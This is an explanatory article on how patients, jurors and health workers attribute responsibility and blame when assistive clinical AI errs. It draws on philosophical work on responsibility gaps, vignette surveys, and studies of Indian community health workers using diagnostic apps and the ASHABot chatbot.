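# How laypeople attribute moral agency to assistive AI in clinical settings

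## What it means to hold a clinical AI responsible, and how researchers measure it

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, sort arriving patients by urgency and suggest treatments. Most of these systems are assistive, meaning that they recommend, flag, predict or converse while a human, at least formally, makes the decision. Assistive systems that advise clinicians are called decision support. When the advice is wrong and a patient is harmed, the people who judge the case are often lay users, meaning people without training in AI who use such a system, receive care with its help or judge it. They include patients, jurors, members of the public and community health workers. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and law study whom these people hold responsible, and whether they treat the machine as a moral agent, something that can do right or wrong and can properly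 be held responsible for it.

Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, asked members of the German public to judge a short story. During a breast cancer screening, a physician looks at an image of a patient's breast with the help of an AI, which identifies no tumour. The patient, Maria, does have one, but the physician follows the AI's reading and Maria does not get the intervention she needs.

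The physician, the AI, its developers, the hospital and, less obviously, Maria could each be responsible for this. Krügel and colleagues asked about all five, and about the people who had trained the physician.

### Cause, fault, compensation and trust

"Responsible" covers several judgments about Maria's case. One is causal responsibility, the degree to which an agent brought an outcome about, whether or not it was at fault. The AI has some causal responsibility, since a correct reading might have led the physician to the tumour. A scratched lens could be responsible in the same sense, but people would not resent it.

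Moral responsibility also requires that the agent can properly answer for what it did, whether the outcome is good or bad. Blame is the narrower judgment that an agent is at fault for a bad outcome. A physician who studied the image carefully and still missed the tumour can be morally responsible without being to blame. The physician owes Maria an explanation, because the decision was the physician's to make, but may have done nothing wrong.

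Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can fall on someone who is not morally at fault. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2024) point out in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* that the employing institution usually pays a negligence claim, rather than the individual clinician. Trust differs from all of these because it is a readiness to rely on someone or something before the outcome is known. Maria may stop trusting the AI after the missed tumour without thinking that it wronged her, much as people stop trusting an inaccurate thermometer.

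Researchers can test how much such distinctions matter to ordinary respondents, and Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) did so with bail decisions in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*. In two studies of about 200 participants each, people read about real defendants and rated an AI program and a human judge on statements covering eight notions of responsibility. The AI and the judge were advisers in one study and decision-makers in the other. The statements covered whether the agent had the skills for the task, whether it should justify its advice, whether its decision had led to the outcome, and whether it "should compensate those harmed by the re-offense", among other things.

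The answers fell into two clusters. The first was task, authority, skill and obligation, which participants attributed clearly more to humans than to the AI. The second was cause, blame, praise and liability, which they attributed to both to a mostly similar degree. Researchers will therefore find a wide gap between human and machine if they ask whose job it was to protect the defendant, but may find almost none if they ask whom to blame.

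### What philosophers require of a moral agent

Most philosophical accounts set at least two conditions on moral responsibility, which Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe as knowledge and control. The agent must have some minimal knowledge of what it is doing and some minimal influence over it. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, adds a capacity for normative judgement, which is the ability to judge options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements. According to List, animals pursue goals but do not bear responsibility, because they lack this capacity.

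The physician in Maria's case meets all three conditions, at least roughly. Maria can ask why the physician went along with the AI. The physician can give a reason, hear that it was a poor one, and act differently next time because of that. Maria cannot argue with an image reader in this way. Its developers can change its output by retraining it, but that is adjusting an instrument. List grants that AI systems do not yet meet his conditions, and suggests that weaker systems are perhaps best seen as "advanced tools".

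Other writers apply stricter criteria for moral agency. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a paper on AI-assisted care, follows the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino in requiring a moral agent to understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. AI meets none of these criteria. *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* reports a similar argument by Mario Verdicchio and Andrea Perin, who hold that human moral agency combines autonomy with sentience, the capacity to feel.

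The main disagreement is over whether moral agency requires consciousness. If it does, better reasoning alone will not make a system a moral agent. If responding to reasons is enough, whether a particular system qualifies is an empirical question, and a language model that produces moral reasons on request is a harder case than a tumour detector. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that such output only imitates rational thinking. Both standards lead to the same conclusion about the decision support in Maria's story.

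### The dispute over a responsibility gap

If the AI cannot answer for the missed tumour, there may be no human who can either. Matthias (2004) argued this about learning machines in *The responsibility gap*. His premise is that it is just to hold a person responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns a house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

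Learning machines upset this arrangement. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its makers can test its behaviour but cannot inspect what it has learned. Some systems also keep learning in use by trial and error, which makes errors part of how they work. Neither maker nor operator can predict what such a machine will do in a given case. Matthias concludes that blaming the maker or operator would be unjust and that giving up the machines is not realistic. This leaves a responsibility gap, where no human seems to have had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible for a harm.

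One of Matthias's examples is a medical system that identifies lung cancer cells on microscope images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms, which can cost patients money and cause them great distress. Matthias rejects the idea of having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the system was meant for places without such experts and would be unnecessary if every machine could have one.

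That reasoning does not apply to Maria's case, because her physician was in the room and looked at the image. Smith and colleagues make an argument that does apply, which is that a physician can be present without being in control. A hospital uses such a system because it is supposed to find what clinicians cannot, and often the system cannot explain its output. A physician who overrules it therefore has little means of telling whether they are correcting an error or making one.

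Matthias's argument is weaker where he infers from unpredictability that the manufacturer is blameless. List accepts that responsibility gaps are possible but denies that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer, since people can be at fault for releasing something whose behaviour they cannot foresee. Matthias himself allows, in a footnote about self-adjusting lifts, that a maker who fails to advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling them. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract on blame for AI errors, reports that Köhler and colleagues go further, arguing that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps.

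List addresses the remaining responsibility gaps by comparing AI systems to companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet no one was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Many philosophers conclude that the company itself should have been held responsible. A well-organised company has procedures for judging what is permissible and acting on that judgement, and outsiders can challenge it with reasons. List argues that if a company can qualify as a moral agent, being made of electronics cannot in principle prevent an AI system from qualifying too.

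The argument appeals because, to be consistent, someone who accepts corporate responsibility needs a special reason to rule out machines. One candidate is that a company responds to reasons only because its members do, and an AI has no members. List replies that the whole must respond to reasons, but how it does so doesn't matter. He also cautions that wanting to fill a gap in responsibility is no evidence that an AI can fill it. A hurricane may do great damage for which no human is responsible, but that does not make the hurricane responsible.

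For now, List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or its legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. Where that is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they are not at fault. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that demanding "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality.

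Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates any special gap in responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sets out the reasoning as a dilemma in which neither case leaves a gap. If someone can trace the harm to a human, that human answers for it. If nobody can, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then the demand that someone answer for the harm is misplaced, as it would be after a lightning strike.

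The dilemma may be too neat. List defines a gap as a case where no one is fully responsible for an act for which a normal human would have been responsible, had a human done it. Maria's missed tumour could fit that definition whether or not anyone is a fitting target for blame. List and Tigard therefore disagree partly about what counts as a gap, since List compares the case with one in which a human had acted, while Tigard asks only whether there is a fitting target for blame. Krügel and colleagues also report Tigard's argument that people already exempt some humans from resentment while still managing and controlling them, and can treat AI the same way. They add that whether laypeople do exempt AI is an open empirical question.

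### How a layperson gets from harm to blame

Lima and colleagues use the Path Model of Blame, a psychological model of how people come to blame an agent. A person who notices that something has gone wrong first asks whether the agent caused it. If not, the person assigns little or no blame. If so, the person asks whether the agent acted on purpose. For an intentional act, the person weighs the agent's reasons. For an unintentional one, such as missing a tumour, the person asks whether the agent should have prevented the outcome and could have. These questions apply easily to a physician. An AI built to find tumours arguably could have found Maria's, but it is stranger to say that it should have, because a duty normally belongs to someone who can recognise it.

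Laypeople may be more willing to hold an AI responsible if they perceive it as having a mind. Psychologists distinguish two dimensions of mind perception, agency (thinking and planning) and experience (feeling). These vary separately, so people may believe that a chess program plans well but feels nothing, and that a newborn baby feels a great deal but cannot plan. Perceived agency makes it easier to think that the machine could have chosen otherwise. Gray, Gray and Wegner established the two dimensions in a 2007 study in *Science*. They found that how much people thought a character deserved punishment correlated much more strongly with its perceived agency than with its perceived experience. Perceived experience correlated instead with the wish to avoid harming the character. Krügel and colleagues found that people who thought machines might develop consciousness assigned the AI more responsibility,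 but this is a correlation, and a single question about consciousness does not separate agency from experience.

People also have a mental model of the system, a working idea of how it produces its output. Maria's story doesn't describe how the system works, so readers may be rating different things when they rate "an artificial intelligence". One may picture a program that compares her scan with thousands of others, while another may picture something like a second doctor.

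People can also blame the wrong human. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from cars, whose crumple zones absorb impact to protect the passengers. Smith and colleagues apply it to clinicians, who they argue shield the software company. They cite an IBM executive's statement that Watson for Oncology, the company's system for ranking cancer treatments, makes recommendations and does not decide what a doctor should do. Finding that laypeople put most of the blame on the physician does not show a moral crumple zone unless the physician also had little control.

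Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It threatens human oversight, the task of checking an AI system's output and stepping in when it is wrong. It is hard to settle how much checking is enough. *Diffused responsibility*, a paper on AI in clinical decisions, describes a clinician who fundamentally disagrees with an AI's treatment recommendation but follows it because, in the clinician's experience, the system has always been right. A juror could consider that careless or, given the track record, sensible.

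### How a vignette experiment works

Nearly all controlled evidence on such judgments comes from vignette experiments, in which people read randomly varied versions of a short story and rate the agents in it. Krügel and colleagues varied four details of Maria's story: whether the adviser was an AI or a human colleague, whether the advice was "tumour" or "no tumour", whether it was true, and whether the physician followed it. Each participant read one of the 16 resulting versions, chosen at random, so a reliable difference in ratings between the AI versions and the colleague versions must come from the change of adviser.

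Participants then rated each party's moral responsibility from 0 ("no responsibility") to 6 ("full responsibility"). A mean of 2 for the AI could come from everyone choosing 2, or from two thirds choosing 0 and one third choosing 6. In the second case, the public would be split over whether machines can be responsible at all. A mean of 2 also does not imply that the AI carries a third of the responsibility. Each party is rated on its own scale and the ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, so a participant can give six parties a 6 each.

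Comparisons between mean ratings are more reliable. They can show that people hold the AI less responsible than a colleague who gave the same advice, or that a party's rating rises when one detail changes. Larger samples can reveal smaller differences. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the means of two groups of 100 is uncertain by about 0.55 points either way. Krügel and colleagues aimed for roughly 100 people per version. Comparing all eight AI versions with all eight colleague versions, with about 800 people on each side, reduces the uncertainty to about 0.2 points.

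The first experiment in *In the loop, out of sync*, with 260 participants, used a scenario in which a hospital AI system wrongly classes a patient as low priority and the patient dies. The researchers varied whether a nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, could merely intervene, or had no part once it was running. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the hospital board differed markedly between the versions with a nurse overseeing the system and the version without, but ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants may have been rating the AI's causal role in the death, which was the same in every version, rather than weighing its fault against anyone else's.

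The questionnaire may encourage such answers. Giving the AI its own row beside the doctor and the hospital implies that it is the kind of thing one can rate. On the German scale from 0 to 6, respondents can reject that idea only by choosing 0, because every other answer counts as some responsibility. Lima and colleagues used a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), which lets respondents disagree openly. Blame and liability had the lowest ratings of all the notions they measured, below cause and praise, whose means were close to zero. People blamed the AI and the human about equally, but were reluctant to blame either. A 2 on the German scale and a −1 on this one are both the third-lowest of seven options, but the first would be reported as some responsibility and the second as disagreement.

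The harm is also imaginary, which removes the emotion and other features of a real judgment. Readers of Maria's story learn that the advice was wrong before they judge the physician, who had to decide without knowing. Real jurors also know the outcome, but they hear the rest of the evidence, argue with one another and make a decision that can cost somebody money or end a career. Participants' ratings have no such consequences. A vignette experiment cannot show how well these ratings predict complaints, lawsuits or verdicts.

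Finally, both studies recruited participants online and excluded careless readers. In the German survey, 1,653 of the 2,376 participants answered both control questions about the story correctly, and only their ratings counted. Krügel and colleagues describe their sample as representative of Germany. The American participants in Lima and colleagues' studies were much less typical of their country. About half had a university degree, against 30% of the population, and nearly 60% called themselves liberal, against about a third. People aged 65 and over made up 1% of one sample and under 3% of the other, against 15% of the population. This gap may matter more for opinions about medicine than about bail, because that age group has the most illness and the most scans.

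## Community health workers in rural India and a diagnostic app

Online surveys miss people who do not use computers. For *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 community health workers in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, none of whom used a computer. When asked what they understood by artificial intelligence, all said they knew nothing about it or had not heard of it. These workers would operate a diagnostic app and explain its results to families.

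India has nearly a million community health workers, officially called Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs. They are women from the villages they serve, typically with a high-school education, and the government pays them by the task. An ASHA visits homes to check on pregnant women and newborns, encourage vaccination, give family planning advice and refer sick patients to a clinic. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024), a study of a chatbot for ASHAs, reports that they receive three to four weeks of initial training and that each serves about 1,000 people. A nurse-midwife with 18 months of training supervises the ASHAs of several villages, so she is often hard to reach. An ASHA cannot order a family to do anything, and her work depends on their believing her.

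### The pneumonia video

The app in the 2021 study was fictional. In summer 2020, the researchers sent each worker a two-and-a-half-minute Hindi video, then interviewed her by telephone for about 40 minutes. In the video, an ASHA visits a mother whose baby has a fever and a cough. She examines the baby, suspects pneumonia and scans the baby with her phone's camera. The app reports a very high breathing rate and chest indrawing (the chest wall pulling inward with each breath), and diagnoses pneumonia.

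Eight workers saw a version in which the mother is delighted with the app. The other 13 saw one in which she distrusts it and decides to take the baby to a clinic. Okolo and colleagues made the second version because they worried that workers would otherwise praise the app to please them. They found no significant differences between the two groups' answers, but with so few people they could have detected only large ones.

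### How the workers thought the app worked

Four workers compared the app to a human mind. One of them, whom the researchers call Maahi, said it "works the same way as our brain". Nine thought the app was looking at the baby for symptoms, and ten thought it followed the same procedure as they did. Eight could not see how a phone could do such a thing. These groups overlap, since a worker could be baffled by the app and still guess that it relied on symptoms.

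The workers who thought that the app measured breathing were repeating what the ASHA in the video says. They did not know how an image classifier gets from a picture to a diagnosis. Its developers collect many images that experts have labelled, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. Given a new image, the classifier outputs the label that best fits the patterns in the training images. It can therefore misdiagnose a baby who looks unlike the babies in those images, even when nothing has malfunctioned and the photograph is sharp.

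Some workers also overestimated the app, reasoning that if it could recognise pneumonia, it could recognise other conditions, such as diarrhoea, coronavirus, cancer and even hunger. A classifier can only output the labels its developers gave it, so this inference fails, though it would be fair for a nurse, whose skill at one diagnosis is evidence of general training.

Seventeen of the 21 workers said they would trust the app, a few of them because it was a machine, like the other equipment they used. Okolo and colleagues find this trust worrying because the speaker in the video, a fellow ASHA, mentions that the app makes mistakes. But the same line also describes the app as tested and highly effective, and the app goes on to confirm the speaker's own diagnosis. Workers who had only this video to go on therefore had some reason to trust the app.

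### What they expected when it went wrong

The workers expected the app to fail in the same ways as their other equipment. They mentioned thermometers that had given wrong readings during COVID-19 screening, unclear photographs, flat batteries and servers that were down. Twelve said they would simply run the app two or three times. Fifteen were confident that their experience would tell them when a diagnosis was wrong, and said they would repeat the scan until the app agreed with them. Only one considered that she might miss an error.

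The workers' confidence partly reflects the wording of the question. The interviewers asked what a worker would do if the app gave an incorrect diagnosis, so she already knew the app was wrong. They also asked whose opinion she would trust if the app contradicted her. This question leaves open who is wrong, as is always the case with a real patient, and six workers chose the app.

The workers' answers about trust bear on whom families or supervisors would blame, though Okolo and colleagues did not ask about blame. Nineteen workers thought patients would believe them over the app, because they sit with the parents, touch the child and explain things. This also means they have the most trust to lose. A worker with the pseudonym Kaamini expected that families would be annoyed by a conflicting diagnosis and might stop trusting her, and that telling them the machine had a problem would not help.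 Three workers said they would hide such conflicts from the family. Kaamini would pretend to feel ill and come back later.

The workers mentioned the company behind the app mainly when talking about breakdowns, when they would call it for help as they would call a phone company. Several workers hoped the app's records would show their supervisors how much work they did. None of the reported answers describes a supervisor blaming a worker for the app's mistake.

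### From a wrong mental model to a wrong attribution

None of these workers had used the app, so how a mistaken idea could lead to misplaced blame has to be inferred from what they said they would do. Suppose a baby has pneumonia and the app misses it because its training images included few babies like this one.

An ASHA who thinks of the app as a kind of thermometer takes "no pneumonia" as a measurement. When her own examination suggests otherwise, she assumes that either the scan went badly or she has misjudged the baby. She does not know that the app was trained on images, so she does not consider that those images could be at fault. She scans again, which would help if the first photograph had been blurred. But a fault in the training will probably produce the same result, which now looks like confirmation. She defers to the app, as six of the workers said they would, and the baby gets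 worse.

The ASHA will probably conclude that she scanned badly or should have known better. The family, who trusted her more than the app, will blame her too. In the Path Model of Blame, people first ask whether an agent caused the harm. Nobody thinks of the developers as a cause, so they escape blame. The ASHA becomes a moral crumple zone, meaning she takes the blame for the app's failure, partly because she blames herself.

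Repeated scanning can also mislead a worker who trusts her own judgment. Suppose she wrongly thinks a baby has only a cold, and each scan has an independent 80% chance of being right. A single scan then has at most a 20% chance of matching her diagnosis. If every wrong scan shows a cold, and she scans up to three times but stops at the first match, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. After a match, she will believe the app confirmed her diagnosis, although she in effect chose the result. If the baby is harmed, the app will seem to share the blame for her mistake.

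Workers who compare the app with a human mind may expect it to learn from correction. Ten workers were willing to override a wrong diagnosis by entering corrected data, and one of them wanted to "correct and educate the app". A trainee who repeated a mistake after being corrected would deserve some reproach. But the app may not change until its developers retrain it, so a worker who blames it for not learning is blaming the wrong party. Whether workers think of the app as a thermometer or a pupil, they are likely to overlook the people who built it and the officials who decided to use it.

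### Explanations that workers read as symptoms

An obvious remedy is to have the app show how it reached its diagnosis. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, tried this with 35 community health workers in the same state. Each worker photographed a life-size baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow, and a tablet then displayed a diagnosis of neonatal jaundice, a yellowing of the skin caused by too much bilirubin in the blood. No AI was running, and the researchers had chosen the diagnosis before each interview.

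The tablet also displayed two explanations, which the researchers had simplified from LIME and SHAP. These popular methods explain a single prediction by estimating how much each part of the input pushed the model towards or away from its output. For a photograph, they produce a copy with the influential regions marked. Jaundice spreads from the head towards the hands and feet as it worsens, so a diagnosis of severe jaundice came with marks on the hands and feet. For moderate jaundice, the marks were on the shoulders, arms, torso and legs.

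Almost all the workers understood what the app was for, and a few guessed that it relied on skin colour. But they took the marks on the pictures to show where the baby had jaundice, not which regions had led to the diagnosis. One worker read yellow boxes as infected parts of the body and green boxes as healthy ones. All of them knew that jaundice affects the whole body, but they overlooked this when discussing the pictures.

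The workers had the most trouble with the SHAP display, which showed the original photograph beside three marked copies, one for each level of severity, in order of the model's confidence. Some workers thought the images showed one baby getting better and then relapsing, while others thought they showed several babies. Only one of the 35 understood the colour scale. One worker read a confidence of 95% as a body temperature in Fahrenheit, until she saw the other two values, 3 and 2. Another guessed, roughly correctly, that the confidence labels showed which results to trust more.

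The design contributed to this confusion. Staff at a local organisation had warned that red signals danger in public health messages, so the researchers switched to marking the influential regions in yellow. But the doll was also yellow, and jaundice, the disease being diagnosed, turns the skin yellow. Later versions replaced colour with outlines and written labels, which helped a few workers. One explained correctly that the stomach, feet, chest and shoulders played a larger role in telling the computer that the baby had jaundice. Most still took the marks for symptoms, and one thought the stomach mattered most because it had the biggest circle.

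Confusing the regions that look jaundiced with the regions that influenced the app does little harm when the app is right, because they are then the same. They differ when the app is wrong. If an app had relied on the colour of a blanket, a mark on the blanket would reveal the error, but only to someone who knew that the marks show what influenced the app.

The explanations thus gave workers more confidence in the app without giving them a better way to check it. Okolo and colleagues report that most workers already trusted the diagnosis and that the explanations reinforced this trust. When an explanation contradicted their expectations, they began to doubt their own knowledge of jaundice. Workers still wanted explanations in the app, both to learn from them and to show families that the diagnosis was not arbitrary. Families might then accept a diagnosis because of a picture that neither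 they nor the ASHA could interpret. The study used a doll, which has no true diagnosis, so it could not test whether an explanation would help anyone catch a real mistake.

The closest Hindi word to "predicted" also means "prophecy". From this awkward translation, one worker concluded that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one. Her conclusion was closer to the truth than what most of her colleagues understood from the diagrams.

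### When the tool converses

The chatbot ASHABot answers questions in sentences rather than with a diagram. An ASHA types or speaks a question on WhatsApp. The program searches a collection of government guidelines and ASHA handbooks that doctors have checked, and GPT-4 uses the results to write an answer in Hindi. If the search finds nothing, the chatbot replies that it does not know and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives. It passes on their answer once at least three agree.

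Ramjee and colleagues gave ASHABot to 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Rajasthan for three and a half months in 2024, and presented the results at the CHI 2025 conference. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. A field worker had warned them in a training session of about 15 minutes that the answers might occasionally be wrong. They first asked questions whose answers they knew, and checked other answers against handbooks or with a supervisor. They checked less often as they kept finding the answers to be correct.

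That is a sensible way to come to trust a source, and the bot was fairly accurate. Two doctors who reviewed its answers before deployment scored their accuracy at 94% and 85%. Even so, a run of good answers can lead to automation bias, where users stop checking and miss the errors. The ASHAs also appreciated that the bot told them when it had no answer. This may have made them trust its other answers more, although a language model can also be wrong without any warning.

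The conversational format led a few ASHABot users to think that a person was answering, whereas the workers in the pneumonia study compared their app to a brain or a machine. One ASHABot user typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she assumed that the man who had introduced her to the bot would read it. Another thought a woman was answering because the audio messages had a female voice. The researchers had given the bot a female identity and a name meaning "a female friend of ASHAs" because pregnancy and childcare are sensitive subjects. Users who thought a person was answering were partly right, since nurse-midwives did answer some questions, but they reached an agreed answer on only 19.

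This matters for blame because a person, unlike a thermometer, can be careless or indiscreet. If the first woman had sent her question and received bad advice, she might well have blamed the field worker, who would not have written it. Another ASHA did not dare to ask about domestic violence because she feared that the question would be recorded and someone could trace it to her.

It is also harder to tell where a wrong answer comes from. In a pilot with 374 questions, nine answers were inaccurate, and three of those errors came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent dosages. The bot's welcome messages mentioned its partnership with the state health ministry, and one ASHA trusted it because "whatever the government says is correct". She would have had no reason to suspect the official documents.

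ASHAs said they were more inclined to rely on the bot than on their nurse-midwife if the two disagreed. But the ASHA who sent the most messages (555) rejected two of its answers, both of them correct. The bot advised taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She believed they should be taken at night after food, and her nurse-midwife agreed with her. She also refused to believe that an ASHA's duties include helping victims of violence. Her doubts came from what she had learned before, not from an understanding of when language models fail.

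### The same advice in four voices

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, isolated the effect of how a chatbot frames its advice. They showed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan four WhatsApp chatbots with identical health content. One was neutral, one reported what other ASHAs often do, one told stories from fellow ASHAs, and one spoke formally as the health department. The researchers tested whether the ASHAs followed correct advice and resisted incorrect advice, which they call calibrated trust. Some scenarios had a clear answer in the official protocol, while in others the guidance clashed with conditions in the village.

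The ASHAs liked the stories best, but often trusted them even when the advice was wrong. They liked the health department's voice least, but its bureaucratic tone led them to pause, cross-check and resist advice that seemed inconsistent. Both effects were stronger in the ambiguous scenarios, where ASHAs most need help and find it hardest to tell whether the advice is good. A developer who chooses the voice users prefer may therefore make them most likely to accept wrong advice.

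ASHABot seems to be evidence for the opposite, because the government's name increased trust in it. The ministry endorsed the bot, but it spoke as a friend, so its users never encountered an official tone. Wadhwa and colleagues also provide better evidence of uncritical reliance, because they deliberately included wrong advice, whereas Ramjee and colleagues relied on what ASHAs told them about a bot that was mostly right.

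When an ASHA follows a wrong answer that the app gives in a fellow ASHA's voice and a patient is harmed, she has less control over the error than she appears to have. The designer has more control than it seems, having chosen the form of advice she was least likely to check. This is easy to overlook when it is tempting to say that she should have checked.

### Workload and rank

ASHAs may also defer to a machine for reasons unrelated to how they picture it. In the district where Ramjee and colleagues worked, an ASHA usually visits about ten households in a six-hour day. ASHAs told the researchers that superiors had scolded them for not knowing basic things and often gave short answers, while the bot was patient and private. One nurse-midwife complained about "silly questions". In the pneumonia study, a worker refused to enter corrections into the app because it would add to her workload.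 A software engineer in the same position might also take the quick answer without arguing.

The nurse-midwives, who were better trained, reacted to such pressure too. Most ignored questions they could not answer, because they did not want their ignorance on record. A few felt the bot reduced their personal liability by merging several people's replies into one. The nurse-midwives were supposed to be the human check on the system, but in 93% of the cases where the bot could not answer, the ASHA never received an answer from them either.

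Deference to rank explains some of the findings less well. Someone who defers to superiors is unlikely to prefer a bot to her supervisor unless she sees the bot as speaking for the ministry. If ASHAs simply deferred to authority, they should have followed the health department's voice most readily, but that was the voice they questioned.

Workload and rank also do not explain why someone would read a confidence value as a temperature or think that a field worker is writing a chatbot's replies. Ramjee and colleagues cite earlier work on a tool that lets ASHAs compare their expectations of an AI with its behavior, and report that this reduced overreliance. The tool does not change a worker's hours or rank, so the result suggests that her mental model of the AI affects overreliance independently of both.

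Both explanations are probably right, but they apply to different steps. An ASHA needs a roughly correct mental model to suspect that an output is wrong. Workload and rank then determine how hard it is for her to act on the suspicion. Training alone will not help much if she then has to telephone a busy supervisor who may scold her, and a kinder supervisor can help only an ASHA who already suspects an error.

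Health workers elsewhere also sometimes leave the decision to the app. *Frontline Health Workers' Perspectives* (Quilter, 2026) reports interviews and group discussions with 36 health workers in Kenya, none of them dermatologists, who had used an image-reading app on real patients for several months. Most used it as an aid alongside their own examination, but a minority said they deferred to its diagnosis. The app lists several possible conditions and labels each as low, medium or high confidence, which may make it easier to treat the output as a suggestion. The Kenyan workers had also attended a training workshop and already managed patients with skin conditions as part of their jobs, so it is impossible to say which of these differences mattered.

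Eleven of the 47 people who had used the app missed the final session, and they may have liked the app less than the others did. Those who attended said they now treated more patients themselves instead of referring them. This saves patients a journey, but it also means that specialists see fewer of the patients the app has misdiagnosed.

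## Patients asked who answers for a decision made with AI

The health workers in Uttar Pradesh could only guess how families would react to a wrong diagnosis from an app. For *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Schneider, Liedtke and colleagues (2025) asked patients such questions directly. They held three online focus groups (moderated group discussions) with 18 patients in Germany, aged 24 to 76, between April 2021 and April 2022.

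Each of the three groups discussed one system. The kidney group heard about an app that forecasts the course of chronic kidney disease and helps to plan treatment. The surgery group heard about a system, similar to a surgical robot, that guides the surgeon during an operation and recommends where to cut. The home ventilation group heard about a device that gives carers and relatives instructions for looking after a ventilated patient, including in an emergency. The researchers then asked what participants thought of introducing the system and how it would affect the relationship between patients and professionals. Each discussion lasted nearly two hours. The participants came from self-help groups, and none had experience of AI decision support in their own care.

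### Why patients want the doctor to be responsible

The participants mainly saw the systems as tools or aids for the professional, and they thought responsibility lies with whoever acts. One surgical patient said it stays with the person "who guides the knife". Another reasoned that the AI gives the surgeon suggestions, not instructions, and that "whoever has the decision has the responsibility".

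The surgeon who operates usually also makes the decisions, but one who cuts wherever the system recommends has, in effect, stopped deciding. Participants feared this kind of deference. One worried that an inexperienced surgeon would rely on the device in a difficult operation and make a mistake, and others expected doctors to lose skills. Taken literally, the second patient's rule would excuse a doctor who had stopped deciding, which is surely not what the patient meant. It makes more sense to read the rule as saying that the doctor ought to decide and is at fault for leaving the decision to the machine.

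Some of the participants' reasons were practical. They also named manufacturers, developers, IT specialists and hospitals as responsible, but doubted that a patient could hold a company to account. One pointed out that patients would first have to prove that the device had made an error. Another wanted liability settled before the system came into use, with the surgeon alone responsible, so that patients would not have to claim damages from the manufacturer. Participants also wanted a contact person they could reach in a critical situation.

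None of these reasons implies that the doctor is at fault. But Schneider and colleagues conclude that patients who see the system as a tool are more likely to hold professionals responsible for its wrong predictions, even though these patients know that professionals can hardly bear this responsibility. The doctor would then be a moral crumple zone, and patients would be at least partly aware of it. One participant doubted that doctors would accept such a risk. Another noted that a doctor may not be free to refuse the system, because managers care about the clinic's reputation.

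### When the tool disagrees with the doctor

Some participants also compared the system to a second opinion. A member of the kidney group imagined the app and the doctor recommending different things, the app drawing on a great deal of data and the doctor perhaps on experience of a similar case. This participant would be "completely lost" and would trust both less.

The same groups described the AI both as a tool and as something like a colleague. It may seem like a tool only until it recommends a treatment the doctor disagrees with. A stethoscope can't cause such a disagreement, because the doctor has to interpret the sound. Schneider and colleagues take the two descriptions as a sign that patients are unsure of the system's role. They warn that if doctors withdraw from the conversation, patients may have to weigh the system's advice alone and carry the responsibility for a choice they lack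 the expertise to make.

In the home ventilation group, the important disagreement was between the device and the patient. One participant described a device warning that a patient is getting far too much air, while the patient wants the extra air because it makes speaking easier. The carer has to follow either the warning or the patient's wishes. The participant claimed a "right to medical irrationality", which such a device would undermine. The surgical patients' rule of thumb gives no clear answer here, because the carer acts but the decision should be the patient's. If the carer sided with the patient and something went wrong, the carer would also have ignored a warning.

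### Physicians who answer for software they do not control

For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 patients with localised prostate cancer at the University Hospital of Liège in Belgium during 2025. They then held interviews and focus groups with 16 patients and interviewed 11 physicians. The survey described a tool that combines blood tests, medical history and magnetic resonance images to assess whether a patient needs a biopsy.

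The patients wanted an identifiable human to be responsible. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. The physicians agreed that responsibility stays with them, but objected that they do not control how the software is designed or works. One radiologist complained that the software always gives an answer and never indicates uncertainty. Another said the software is "not worth the money" if radiologists must still supervise everything and remain responsible, and that it would be better if the developers took responsibility. A third felt pressure to adopt AI so as not to "miss the boat", although it saved no time in reading scans.

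The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a radiologist can explain to a patient why she followed or rejected the software's output without accepting blame for flaws in the software.

Koshmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the way they asked about responsibility may partly explain why patients focused on physicians. Their interview guide has an open question about who should be responsible for an error, followed by one about whether it should be the doctor, the AI developer or both. The second question leaves out the hospital and the AI itself.

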